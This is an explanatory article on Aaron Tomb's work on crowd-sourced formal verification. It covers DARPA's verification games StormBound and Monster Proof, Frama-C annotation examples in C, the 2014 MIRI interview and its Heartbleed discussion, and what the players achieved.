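# Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification

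## Software proof and Aaron Tomb's work up to 2013

Aaron Tomb is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every possible input. In 2007 Tomb joined Galois, a company in Portland, Oregon, that specialises in such methods. The software engineering conference ICSE lists Amazon Web Services as a later affiliation. In May 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification*, a short interview by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time. Muehlhauser asked about StormBound, an online game whose untrained players help to prove that software is free of certain flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the game.

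The interview is interesting mainly for its timing. The first version of the game had been public for about five months, the team was designing a second, and Tomb guessed what such methods might do in the next five to ten years. Those years have now passed, so readers can compare his guess with what the players achieved and with how software proof developed through other methods. Both comparisons require some knowledge of how people prove things about programs.

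### Proving that a C function is safe

The function below, in the programming language C, looks for the number `x` among the first `n` elements of the array `a`. It returns the position of the first match, or −1 if there is none.

```c
int find(int *a, int n, int x) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] == x) return i;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

Suppose the programmer had typed `i <= n` in the loop. C counts array positions from zero, so the function could now read `a[n]`, one place past the end. A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results, and most tests would pass here. If `x` is in the array, the function returns before it reaches `a[n]`. If `x` is absent, the function usually reads whatever number is next in memory and still returns −1. A tester can't try every input either, because an array of ten 32-bit integers has 2^320 possible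 contents.

Reading past the end of an array is an example of undefined behaviour, an operation to which C gives no meaning. The program may crash, leak secret data stored nearby or appear to work. A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do or must never do, and "never perform an operation that C leaves undefined" is therefore a useful one. A stricter specification for `find` would add that it returns −1 only when `x` is absent.

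The function cannot meet even the simpler specification on its own, because a caller might pass an array of ten elements and set `n` to 100. It needs a precondition, which is something that must be true before the code runs for the desired property to hold afterward. Here, the precondition is that `a` points to at least `n` readable integers. Inside the function, the read `a[i]` is safe if `0 <= i < n` holds whenever execution reaches it. This condition is an assertion, a logical statement about the program's data at a given point. An invariant is an assertion that stays true throughout, for example on every pass through a loop. An annotation is an assertion written into the source code so that a verification tool can use it.

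Frama-C, the tool to which StormBound sends its players' results, reads C code with annotations in a notation called ACSL. For `find` they might look like this:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0 && \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result == -1 ==>
      (\forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] != x); */
int find(int *a, int n, int x) {
    int i = 0;
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
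        loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x;
        loop assigns i;
        loop variant n - i; */
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] == x) return i;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the condition that must hold on return. The first loop invariant is that `i` stays within range, and the second is that no element checked so far equals `x`. The `variant` is a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which shows that the loop ends.

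A component of Frama-C called WP, for "weakest precondition", turns all this into formulas. The weakest precondition of a piece of code is the largest set of starting states from which no run violates an assertion, and WP computes it by working backwards. For `0 <= i <= n` to hold after `i = i + 1`, the same statement with `i + 1` in place of `i` must hold before. At that point the invariant held at the start of the pass and the loop condition was true, so WP has to establish:

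(0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n) implies 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n

It passes this to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, bits and arrays can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that make the left side true and the right side false and finds none, so the implication holds for every `i` and `n`. With the mistyped loop, the formula for the array read would be "0 ≤ i ≤ n implies i < n", and the solver would find the counterexample `i = n`.

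Some of the annotations are added automatically. *Formal Verification of kLIBC with the WP Frama-C plug-in*, a 2014 paper Tomb co-wrote with Carvalho, da Silva Sousa and others, describes a second component that inserts an assertion before every division, memory access or arithmetic step that might go wrong. The invariants are harder to produce. Because `n` could be anything, WP does not run the loop, and after the first pass it can rely only on the invariant. Without `0 <= i`, the solver has to allow for i = −5, though no run ever produces it. Programs can guess an invariant that simple, but they do much worse when it must describe, say, the structure of a linked list.

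Carvalho and colleagues tried to verify parts of kLIBC, a small C library that Linux uses while starting up. To prove that `strlen`, whose working part is a one-line loop, returns the length of a string, they wrote nine annotation clauses, one of them only because the tool's then-current release failed without it. They completely verified 14 of 34 string functions and 13 of 23 functions for handling files. For `strcpy`, which copies a string, the solvers settled 16 of 23 formulas. Verification of other functions failed because WP did not yet support memory that a program requests as it runs. Carvalho and colleagues write that the human effort was essentially in finding the annotations. In the interview, Tomb went further, saying that writing annotations can take longer than writing the program did, and that few people know the tools.

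They also found that several functions in a widely used library subtract one from an unsigned counter that is already zero. C defines the result (the counter wraps round to its largest value), and the functions still returned correct answers, so this was more untidy code than a vulnerability.

Frama-C aims to be sound, meaning that it never reports a program to be free of a class of errors when the program contains one, provided Frama-C itself has no bugs. It must therefore report a possible error whenever the solver cannot prove a formula. The cause may be a real flaw, a missing annotation, or a solver that stopped without finding a proof.

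### Why experts could not keep up

Better solvers reduce the labour but cannot eliminate it in general. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Making a bad array read is one such property. If a bad read is added after the last line of a program P that makes no other bad reads, the new program makes a bad read exactly when P finishes. A perfect checker for bad reads could therefore be used to determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

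In *Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification*, Dean, Guarino and colleagues took the theorem as a reason to bring in human intuition. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works on all programs. It does not determine how far automation can get with the programs people actually write, or imply that people will do better where automation stops.

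Their argument from cost is more persuasive. In the 1980s, they write, experts could verify between a few hundred and a few thousand lines of code, while the core of the Unix system 4.3BSD already had about 50,000 in 1986. The best later example was seL4, a very small operating system kernel of about 9,000 lines. Its proof took 11 person-years, plus 9 more to develop the tools. Dean and colleagues then scaled the 11 person-years up to the Linux kernel of January 2008, with its 8.9 million lines:

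- 8.9 million ÷ 9,000 × 11 comes to about 11,000 person-years.
- Spread over the world's estimated 4,000 experts in formal methods, that is nearly three years of work.
- At $93,000 a year, an average software engineer's salary, the bill is about $1 billion.

They called even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that effort grows only in proportion to the number of lines and that every expert alive could work productively on one project. Meanwhile, Linux gained another 4.5 million lines, so they concluded that the process "will never converge".

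By their own figures, 4,000 experts working at the seL4 rate would cover about 3.3 million lines a year against growth of about 1.6 million, and would catch up in five or six years. The claim that they would never catch up also depends on developers continually rewriting old code, which can break finished proofs. The seL4 team also proved that its kernel meets a full specification, which is much more than proving the absence of undefined behaviour, so simpler proofs would probably take less effort than the seL4 rate suggests. Still, nobody is going to assign an entire profession to one kernel for five years. By any reasonable estimate, the shortage of people who can write annotations holds verification back.

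### Tomb's research before the games

Tomb had already worked on that shortage in another way, by looking for errors that a tool can find without annotations. According to QCon London's *Speaker* page, all three of his computer science degrees are from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The web page *Cormac Flanagan* lists Tomb among the students and alumni of Flanagan, a professor there whose earlier projects include Houdini, a system for inferring annotations automatically. The earliest paper on dblp's *Aaron Tomb* page is one he wrote with Flanagan in 2005 on inferring types, the labels that tell a compiler what kind of data a variable holds. In 2007 Tomb published work with David Herman and Flanagan on gradual typing, which checks some types before a program runs and others while it runs, and a paper with Guillaume Brat and Willem Visser on detecting runtime errors.

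Tomb moved to Galois that same year with the doctorate unfinished; ICMC's *Aaron Tomb* biography dates it to 2011. Its subject was a technique for identifying inconsistent assumptions in source code. The idea that such assumptions point to bugs was about ten years old. Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, had inferred programmers' "beliefs" from their code and checked them against each other for contradictions. A small example:

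```c
if (p == NULL)
    log_error("no packet");
return p->length;
```

The test in the first line is useful only if the pointer `p` can be null, meaning that it points to nothing. But the last line follows `p`, and following a null pointer is undefined behaviour that normally crashes the program. Either the test is useless or the last line is a bug, and one can tell this without knowing the rest of the program.

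Tomb and Flanagan (2012) rebuilt this idea on weakest preconditions, the same calculus that WP uses, in *Detecting inconsistencies via universal reachability analysis*. Blackshear and Lahiri (2013) summarise the method in *Almost-Correct Specifications*. For each conditional statement, the analysis makes two versions of the procedure, called wedges, and blocks one branch in each. It reports an inconsistency if a wedge fails on all inputs. The example has one conditional, so it has two wedges. The analysis reports the wedge that admits only a null `p`, because every run ends in the crash. In the other wedge, `p` is never null and some runs finish normally, so the analysis reports nothing.

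The wedge method is attractive because its warnings are seldom false. An ordinary verifier that examines one procedure at a time would flag `return p->length` even without the test above it, since some caller might pass a null pointer. Blackshear and Lahiri write that too many false alarms like this deter average developers from adopting verification tools. The wedge method gives no warning there, because some inputs succeed. It also misses real bugs. Blackshear and Lahiri give the example of a function that frees two blocks of memory inside a branch, lacks the `return` that should follow, and frees both again. By their analysis, the method would not report this bug. Tomb and Flanagan claimed full verification only for closed programs, those with no unknown code, and otherwise presented the technique as a way of finding bugs.

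Mature software contains such contradictions. *Conflict-Directed Graph Coverage*, a paper by Schwartz-Narbonne, Schäf and colleagues that cites Tomb and Flanagan and uses a related technique, reports one in Bouncy Castle, a Java cryptography library. A method for comparing two objects checked whether a field was null in both and, if it was, went on to a line that crashes when the field is null.

At Galois, Tomb turned to tools for verifying software in use. In 2013 he and four co-authors published a paper on the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), Galois's tool for proving that code computes the same results as a specification.

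### The origin of the verification games

DARPA's Crowd Sourced Formal Verification programme (CSFV) took the opposite approach to the missing annotations, which was to find many more people to write them. Dean and colleagues trace the programme partly to Regina Dugan, then DARPA's director, who was interested in applying crowdsourcing to computer security. They also trace it to discussions with the computer scientists Michael Ernst and Jeannette Wing, which began in November 2010 at a workshop on usable verification hosted by Microsoft Research and led to the idea of turning proof problems into games. Ernst was a natural person to ask, since his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2000 doctoral dissertation titled "Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants", and the game that Tomb later worked on would ask people to do something similar by eye.

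The difficulty was designing a puzzle that strangers would enjoy and whose solution would translate back into a usable piece of a proof. DARPA's stated aim for the programme was to investigate whether large numbers of non-experts could perform formal verification "faster and more cost-effectively than conventional processes", meaning experts using their usual tools.

The Verigames website opened in December 2013. DARPA announced five free games in *Verigames Portal Offers the Chance to Do Serious IT Security While Playing* (2013): CircuitBot, Flow Jam, Ghost Map, StormBound and Xylem. CircuitBot used teams of robots to represent the problem of working out which memory locations in a C program may hold the addresses of which others. Flow Jam's cable networks represented constraints on the types in a Java program. In StormBound, the game from Galois, players looked for patterns in streams of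 symbols from a running program's memory. Government rules on research volunteers restricted all five games to adults. The games examined open-source software that companies and government agencies might be running, so DARPA promised to notify the organisation responsible for the software if play revealed potentially harmful code.

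## StormBound and the May 2014 interview

Galois built StormBound with the video game studio voidALPHA for players who might never have seen C code. Players look for patterns in magical energy to save their planet, and describe each pattern by casting a "spell". Each spell is an assertion about a program, but the screen shows no numbers or formulas. In their part of the paper by Dean and colleagues, Tomb and Aaron Cammarata of voidALPHA list "completely hide the math" among the aims of the design.

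### From a running program to a spell

Jef Bell, a colleague of Tomb's at Galois, explained the procedure in a blog post, and Muehlhauser opened the interview with a long quotation from it. The steps are these:

1. The team chooses the properties to prove. For StormBound these were the absence of common classes of security flaw in C programs.
2. It picks out the points in the source code where such a flaw could occur. A typical program has a great many, and it is often hard to work out exactly what must be true at each.
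3. It runs the program many times, in scenarios that resemble real use, and records the data in memory whenever execution reaches one of those points.
4. The recordings from one point become one level of the game. Galois had an automated process for making these puzzles.
5. Players experiment with the data, look for something that all the recordings have in common, and cast spells to describe it.
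6. The system turns the spells into assertions, pools those from everyone who played the same level, and passes them to Frama-C, which attempts the proof.

The invented function below adds the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. The buffer `buf` has room for `size` bytes and already holds `len` characters.

```c
void finish(char *buf, int size, int len) {
    buf[len] = 0;
}
```

The write is safe if `0 <= len < size`. Suppose the team runs the program and records these values just before it:

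| Recording | `len` | `size` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 32 |
| 5 | 63 | 64 |

If the game drew each number as a bar, a player would see five pairs in which the first bar is always shorter. The spell for that pattern becomes the assertion `len < size`. Another player may notice that no length is ever negative, which gives `0 <= len`. Once the system has pooled these assertions, they can be added to the source code as preconditions of `finish`. The solver can then easily show that the write stays inside the buffer.

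That only moves the problem to the code that calls `finish`, where Frama-C has to prove that both preconditions hold. Say the caller looks like this:

```c
if (len <= size) finish(buf, size, len);
```

Now Frama-C must prove that `len <= size` implies `len < size`, which is false when `len` equals `size`. A message of exactly 16 characters in a 16-byte buffer would put the zero one place past the end. None of the five runs included such a message, so the players' pattern fit everything they saw even though it is false in general. If the programmer changes `<=` to `<`, the proof succeeds.

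This check makes it reasonable to accept assertions from strangers. A wrong guess wastes the verifier's time but cannot get an unsafe program past it, as long as the verifier proves every assertion before relying on it. Preconditions on functions that outside code calls are an exception, because there is no caller to check and a person has to decide whether to accept them. A correct guess can also waste time. For example, a player could correctly point out that every `size` in the table is a power of two, but this would not help show that the write is safe.

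Bell justified using people by saying that computers are not always good at finding what a set of data has in common, while people are very good at spotting visual patterns. The example doesn't support this argument, because a program can compare every pair of recorded numbers and keep the relations that always hold, which is roughly what Ernst's earlier work on likely invariants did. Players are useful only for finding patterns that such a program would not test.

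### Simple patterns and unfinished proofs

Muehlhauser began by asking how many people had played, and whether they had found anything that would have been very difficult for an automated search to find. Tomb said that thousands of players had described over 100,000 patterns, but indicated that they had not yet found anything that difficult. The first version of the game let players express only a fairly restricted class of assertions, and most of the ones they had sent in were simple and "likely discoverable using automated techniques".

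By then, Galois had mainly learned what kept players interested and what drove them away. It had also found that it needed some kinds of results that the interface did not encourage and, in a few cases, did not allow. Tomb expected the second version to produce assertions that automated tools could not.

Muehlhauser next asked how anyone would know whether StormBound, or the whole DARPA programme, had succeeded. He suggested there was a substantial chance that crowdsourcing couldn't work with current verification techniques. Tomb would not speak for DARPA, but his test for a single piece of software was whether the verification tool completed its proof. Galois was applying this test to large open-source programs critical to the internet's infrastructure, rather than to toy problems.

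The game had not succeeded by that test. Tomb said players had come up with some useful annotations but had missed others that a complete proof would need. In the table above, for example, the relation between the two columns is easy to notice, while the absence of negative numbers hardly seems worth mentioning, but the proof needs both facts. Players also could not learn from the game which facts mattered. Tomb and Cammarata write that determining whether a true assertion was useful could take days. The plan for the second version was to give players much more context about the goal of the proof, in the game's own terms.

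Tomb's test is better suited to judging a program than a crowd. A finished proof shows that the annotations were sufficient, but DARPA wanted to know whether non-experts could supply them faster and more cheaply than experts. Answering that also means counting the hours each group spent. Tomb also hoped for less from the second version than his test requires, since he spoke of "significant verification progress" and not of finished proofs.

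### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, less than two months before the interview, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used library that implements the encryption behind "https" web addresses. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler (2014) lists Google, Yahoo, Netflix and Wikipedia among the affected sites. He also describes a breach at the hospital company Community Health Systems that began through Heartbleed and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients. Only one person was working on OpenSSL full-time when the flaw became public. Muehlhauser asked whether formal verification would likely have caught Heartbleed.

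The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still there. The first computer sends a short message, the payload, together with a number giving its length, and the second sends the payload back. In simplified form, OpenSSL prepared the reply like this:

```c
n2s(p, payload);          /* read the stated length */
pl = p;                   /* the payload starts here */
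memcpy(bp, pl, payload);  /* copy that many bytes into the reply */
```

Nothing here compares the stated length with the length of the message that actually arrived. An attacker could send a single byte, state a length of 65,535, and receive that byte followed by tens of thousands more from the server's memory, possibly including passwords or secret keys. This is the error from the earlier `find` example, a read past the end of an array, and the repair took only a few lines. A heartbeat message has one byte for its type, two for the stated length and at least 16 of padding, so the program must drop the message unless

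1 + 2 + payload ≤ record length − 16

where "record length" is the number of bytes received.

StormBound asked players to find relations like this one, in which an integer must not exceed the size of an array. If Galois had recorded OpenSSL in ordinary use, every snapshot would have satisfied the inequality, because computers normally state the true length. Players could have spotted the pattern, and Frama-C would then have failed to prove it, since nothing in the code enforced it. Tomb did not make this argument, but it is probably the best case for the method, in which players identify what normally holds and verification reveals that an attacker can break it. Tests drawn from normal use would have missed the flaw, and Wheeler partly blames the failure to find it earlier on the habit of testing mostly with correct input.

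Tomb himself answered yes. He said that any sound tool able to prove the absence of undefined behaviour in C "would have failed to prove that OpenSSL was safe". Whether the failure helped to identify the nature of the bug would depend on the tool, but it would at least indicate that there was one and roughly where.

The first claim follows from the definition of soundness. The second is too generous, because a proof can also fail for lack of annotations, and OpenSSL had none of the kind needed. Frama-C would have raised alarms throughout the library, including the one that mattered. John Regehr, a computer science professor at the University of Utah, made the underlying point in another context when he observed in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed* that it is trivial to write a fast analyser that flags Heartbleed, because it can flag every line. A failed proof becomes informative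 only after someone has supplied the annotations and dealt with the other alarms.

Tomb referred readers to a "nice blog post" by Regehr that mentions using Frama-C for the job. This was probably *Heartbleed and Static Analysis*, because Regehr's follow-up on Coverity does not mention Frama-C. Geer (2014) sent the addresses of both posts to a cryptography mailing list on 16 April, in *Heartbleed and fundamental crypto programming practices*. Coverity sells a tool that looks for bugs without promising to find them all. According to Coverity's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, Regehr's first post discussed the company's free scans of open-source code, which had found interesting defects in OpenSSL but had missed Heartbleed.

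The reason Coverity's tool missed the flaw helps explain why verification would have been so laborious. Andy Chou, the company's chief technology officer, told Regehr that the tool still missed it after the company adjusted the settings. The path from where data arrives from the network to the faulty copy was too complicated for the tool to follow. Within days, Chou's engineers had a prototype that flagged the bug. It treated any number whose bytes the program reorders as suspect, because programs seldom reorder bytes except in data from outside. This is a clever heuristic based on how people usually write code, but it doesn't guarantee that the tool will catch the next bug.

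In a later post on PolarSSL, a smaller library with the same purpose as OpenSSL, Regehr was as confident as Tomb. If someone had verified the vulnerable version of OpenSSL with sound analysis, he wrote, "it is a certainty" that they would have found Heartbleed, provided that the analysis covered the heartbeat code. He disclosed that he was working that year for TrustInSoft, which had just verified PolarSSL's server code. TrustInSoft's report guaranteed the absence of 16 listed kinds of flaw, but it did not cover the part of the library that handles certificates, where, a reader objected, a potentially serious bug had since turned up. Regehr guessed that a similar report on OpenSSL would be about four times as long and take at least four times the effort.

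Tomb named the same obstacle, the labour of writing annotations, so his "yes" meant that verification would have exposed Heartbleed if anyone had been able to do that work. He hoped StormBound would make verification practical by reducing the effort and expertise it required.

### The forecast

Finally, Muehlhauser asked how broad a range of problems crowd-sourced verification might handle in five to ten years (2019 to 2024). Tomb called his answer very speculative and said it reflected only his own opinions, not those of DARPA or even the rest of the StormBound team.

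Tomb started from interactive theorem provers, naming ACL2, Coq, Isabelle and PVS. In these programs, a person builds a proof step by step and the computer checks each step. Over the previous decade, people had used such tools for proofs in mathematics and software that nobody could feasibly have done correctly by hand. But the tools were slow to use on realistic software and required rare expertise. The designs Galois was considering for the next StormBound borrowed heavily from the provers' technical foundations but had a very different interface.

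This would be a large change for players, who in the first game propose facts and leave the proving to Frama-C. In a theorem prover, they would have to supply the argument themselves. The idea is more plausible than it sounds, because each step in a formal proof applies a fixed rule to expressions of a certain shape, and players can match shapes without knowing what the expressions mean. The computer rejects any step that breaks the rules, but players must still work out which of the many legal steps will advance the proof.

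Tomb said the "key unknown" was how well players without a mathematical background would develop the intuition they needed to make progress. He said that proofs of typical mathematical theorems still tended to rely on deep insight from years of experience, but that the proofs behind basic security properties were often much less intricate than those that occupy mathematicians.

He then described two possible results for the next decade:

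- There could be "a significantly different interface to interactive theorem provers", which might make expert users more efficient.
- "An even more exciting possibility" was a system that would let non-experts "take a stab at proving essentially any mathematical theorem". They would do it by recognising patterns and applying a few relatively simple rules.

In either case he expected the results to be more general than proofs of security properties.

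This forecast is hard to get wrong. Tomb said that he "could see" these outcomes, attached no probability to either, and did not say what would follow if players failed to develop the intuition. Taking a stab at a theorem also falls well short of proving it. The first outcome doesn't require a crowd, since a game designer's interface that helped specialists would count as a success. Still, readers can check two of Tomb's expectations against what happened. He expected progress to come through a better interface between people and provers, with people still finding the proofs, and he expected the methods to spread beyond software security.

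### Why MIRI interviewed verification researchers

Neither Muehlhauser nor Tomb mentions AI in the interview, which is a little odd, given that MIRI researched the risks from machines more intelligent than people. The interview doesn't explain why Muehlhauser chose Tomb, but MIRI's other publications from the period supply a likely reason.

In August 2013, MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) summarised a common view about how to make AI reliable. Testing gives some confidence in a system whose workings are hidden, but a system that people can inspect allows further methods, including formal verification for some logic-based systems. However, many of the most useful AI methods, including neural networks, were among the hardest to inspect. The post also quoted a 1993 complaint by the researcher John Fox that formal methods were difficult, time-consuming and perhaps practical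 only for modest applications. Anyone who shared that concern had good reason to talk to Tomb, who was trying to make verification cheaper.

MIRI made the connection to AI explicit in interviews with other specialists. *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014) opens with a summary of the transparency post for Tacchella, who applies formal methods to complex control systems. In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, the interviewer remarks that AI scientists seem to belong to at least two "cultures" on system safety. In August 2014, MIRI (2014) quoted a 2010 US Air Force report stating that only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified for use, because suitable verification and validation methods were lacking. MIRI added that an AI acting on its own in arbitrary domains looked particularly difficult to verify.

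MIRI also had general reasons for conducting interviews. Its *2013 in review* (2014) explains that the organisation's public research was meant, among other things, to test its assumptions against people who might disagree, to learn things relevant to its strategy, and to build relationships with researchers who might one day contribute. Interviews served these purposes in a few hours of staff time each, whereas an in-depth analysis for the blog took between 10 and 60. The benefits were modest, however. An interview with the computer scientist Greg Morrisett about secure and reliable systems had "weakly confirmed" some of MIRI's assumptions, and one with Josef Urban on automated reasoning had slightly changed its view of the state of that field.

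MIRI published 16 expert interviews in the second half of 2013 and planned at least four a month for 2014. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts 54 for the year, slightly more than planned. Tomb's interview appeared near the end of this effort. Midway through 2014, MIRI made expert interviews a lower priority because of "apparent diminishing returns".

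## What the players contributed, 2013 to 2015

Of the 10,650 people who tried the game StormBound, 7,264 did so within three weeks of its launch in December 2013. About 150 more tried it each week until June 2014, and almost nobody did after that. Tomb and Cammarata published these figures in August 2015, in their part of the paper by Dean and colleagues.

Most players left before they could help. Play began to count towards verification at the end of the sixth tutorial, and only 2,048 players (19.2%) got that far. Tomb and Cammarata took this as a good sign, because only around 3% of players of a typical free game ever start paying for it. They suggested that people who want to contribute to science may be more committed. The comparison is loose, since StormBound required time rather than money.

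Players submitted 142,711 valid assertions in 2,919 hours, or about one every 74 seconds. Tomb had counted over 100,000 when he spoke to Muehlhauser in May 2014, so they did most of this work in the first five months. The hours add up to about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, which is not much for a programme meant to relieve a shortage of labour.

Players contributed to 4,361 of the game's 6,523 levels (66.8%). The levels came from about 300,000 lines of code, and Tomb and Cammarata divide the verification work on that code as follows:

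| Who or what completed it | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Existing automated tools | about 19% |
| Improvements to those tools during the programme | 15% |
| Players' assertions | 15% |
| Nobody | about 51% |

The players did a little over a fifth of the work the tools had left undone. StormBound fell well short of Tomb's own test, which was whether the verification tool completed its proof.

Even in the finished half, properties were verified only in isolation, not across the whole program. In the earlier `finish` example, the write would presumably count as verified even if a caller broke the rule that `len < size`. Tomb and Cammarata called this a weakness and said they were addressing it in their second game.

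### Were the players faster than experts?

Tomb and Cammarata also write that players "touched" about 103 lines of code per hour and helped to verify 15.4. Both numbers come from simple division:

- 300,000 lines ÷ 2,919 hours ≈ 103 lines per hour.
- 15% of 300,000 is 45,000 lines, and 45,000 ÷ 2,919 ≈ 15.4 lines per hour.

The first figure is too high because it includes code from the one-third of levels that no player contributed to. If every level covered the same amount of code, the true figure would be about 69. The second figure is based on the assumption that 15% of the work corresponds to 15% of the lines.

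The 15.4 lines per player-hour for StormBound is not directly comparable with the rate for seL4, a verified kernel whose 9,000 lines took 11 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, the seL4 team verified about 0.4 lines per hour, about a fortieth of the StormBound figure. The seL4 proof was complete and covered a full specification, while the players helped with isolated proofs that certain flaws were absent. The player-hours also leave out the work of the professionals who built the game, prepared its puzzles and ran the verifier. Tomb and Cammarata describe no test in which experts worked on the same code and properties.

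The players' 15% doesn't show that the task needed people, either. Better tools produced an equal gain during the same programme, and Tomb had said in the interview that automated techniques could probably find most of the players' patterns. Tomb and Cammarata add that StormBound did little automated solving, and that they learned how to automate some kinds of solution only during development. To measure what people added, Galois would have had to run an invariant-inference program on the same recordings and credit players only with the proofs it missed.

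### How the design wasted effort

In May 2015, DARPA called the programme a success and said that non-experts had generated hundreds of thousands of annotations, GameSkinny reported. StormBound shows why the number of annotations is a poor measure of success. The game could not immediately check whether a true assertion was useful, so it awarded points even for assertions that no proof needed. Tomb and Cammarata had worried about cheating and sabotage, but neither happened. Instead, well-meaning players submitted many useless assertions because the game rewarded them for doing so.

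Another problem was that StormBound's designers couldn't make the levels gradually harder, as designers of ordinary games do, because the levels came from real code and nobody knew the solutions. A small level could be impossible, while a very large one might need only a single action. Players went from carefully designed tutorials straight into puzzles of any difficulty, a jump the team called "The Bump". The only remedy the team found was more training, so people who had come to help science first faced 30 to 60 minutes of tutorials, and some gave up.

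Puzzles built from real code can also be dull. The University of Washington's team surveyed Flow Jam players about two sets of levels, one built from real Java programs and one that a computer had generated to be as complex as possible. Players gave the artificial levels an average preference rating of 65% and the real ones 30%. The team did not consider this a rigorous comparison, but the result suggests a conflict between what verification needs and what people like to play.

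Some StormBound levels had no solution. A player could confirm this only by making every assertion the interface allowed, which might take days.

Hiding the mathematics also backfired. Tomb and Cammarata had forced their tutorials into the vocabulary of a magical universe, which frustrated players who wanted to know what the things on the screen really were. The research institute SRI International had a similar problem with Xylem, its game about plants. Casual players were not interested in the mathematics, while people who liked the scientific goal wanted more advanced mathematical tools than the game offered. In nine months, Xylem's top 20 players submitted 1,754 invariants.

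Players who wanted to contribute to science did not necessarily want to learn about it. Many skimmed StormBound's tutorials and then complained that they did not understand the game. Tomb and Cammarata admitted that they had no great solution.

### Monster Proof

Their second game, Monster Proof, opened to the public on 27 May 2015. This time the aim was to "completely show the math". Players govern a country of cartoon monsters and solve logic puzzles to gather resources and build roads. According to the press release on Newswise (2015), the game gives players a conclusion, and they have to find the assumption that proves it.

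Where StormBound began with recordings of a running program, Monster Proof begins with the proof. Galois's system works out the weakest precondition of a block of code, and the player looks for an invariant from which that precondition follows. Tomb and Cammarata give a deliberately trivial example:

1. The system needs to establish a < c.
2. It already knows that b < c.
3. The player proposes the invariant a < b.
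4. Since a < b and b < c together imply a < c, the level is solved.

In StormBound, the same player might have reported a < b, a < 100 and a ≠ b without knowing which mattered. Here the player sees the goal from the start, and the game can confirm the answer at once. The verifier must still show that a < b holds in the program.

Most levels were much harder. *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification* (2016) is the final report from Charles River Analytics, the company that ran the Verigames site and studied the second round of games. Its reviewers describe one level in which, with the names simplified, the player was given 1 + s ≤ t and had to prove x + 1 + s ≤ q. Proposing x + t ≤ q should be enough, because 1 + s is at most t. The game apparently rejected this answer, and the reviewers suspected a bug. In other levels, a single term could look like `B[Bull[O[HornedSkull->1]]]`.

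Players who thought a level was unsolvable could bang a gavel and bet on it. If someone else later solved the level, that person collected the bet. If three players reported the same level, the team rewarded them and set the level aside for an expert. This was probably the best idea in either game, because an unsolvable level may indicate that the code is unsafe, and the bet gave players a reason to report such levels.

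Tomb and Cammarata expected a smaller audience that would waste less effort, but there is little evidence about whether players did waste less. Before the public release, Charles River's reviewers found the puzzles satisfying but thought the complexity rose too quickly and the jump from tutorials to real levels was still a problem. Ten people in a usability study had similar trouble and found the tutorials too long. Charles River then analyzed play data and found that players who ignored the game's tools tended to struggle and leave, and that players generally did not complete more levels per session as they went on. This is discouraging for Tomb's "key unknown", whether people without a mathematical background would develop the right intuition, but it isn't conclusive because later levels may have been harder.

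Monster Proof's contribution to verification is not known from public sources. The paper by Tomb and Cammarata appeared while the game was still running, so it could not give final results. Galois does not seem to have published a final report, though other teams' reports are public, including SRI's *Crowd-Sourced Help with Emergent Knowledge for Optimized Formal Verification (CHEKOFV)* (2016). The Verigames site, which carried a feed of the lines of code that Monster Proof had analysed, has closed. The one substantial figure comes from a bug hunt in which Charles River paid members of TopCoder, an online community of programmers, to look for faults in the games. They completed 4,503 Monster Proof levels and reported 25 valid faults. It is unclear how many proofs those levels helped to finish, and these players were programmers rather than the untrained public that DARPA had in mind.

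### Proofs from the other games

The University of Washington's team came closest to passing Tomb's test. Its games, Flow Jam and later Paradox, convert a Java program and a security property into constraints on types. For example, if the program contains `x = y` and `x` may hold only trusted data, then `y` must be trusted too. Each variable in Paradox has two possible settings, and the player tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Computers solve small puzzles like this quickly, so Paradox gives people very large ones and lets them "paint" the regions that an automatic solver should work on next.

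The team used players' annotations to prove that Hadoop-common, about 100,000 lines of a widely used data-processing system, never passes untrusted input to the operating system as part of a command. The University of Washington's *Verification Games* (2016) presents this as the programme's first proof in which software converted a program into a game, then converted players' solutions into annotations that a checker accepted. But the team had already proved the same property by hand and found five bugs in the process. Correcting bugs beforehand made the second proof easier.

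The team also tried to measure how much expert time the players saved. Two developers annotated the same program until the checker accepted it, one starting from plain source code and the other from the players' results:

| Starting point | Checker's running time | Manual work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain source code | 7 minutes | 38 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Players' results | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

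The program needed 23 annotations, all of which were in the players' results, so the second developer only had to confirm that they were right. Dean and colleagues say the program was Hadoop, but in the university's more detailed account it was Nexus-SS, a code repository system of 46,224 lines. The property being verified was that no passwords or cryptographic keys were written into the source code.

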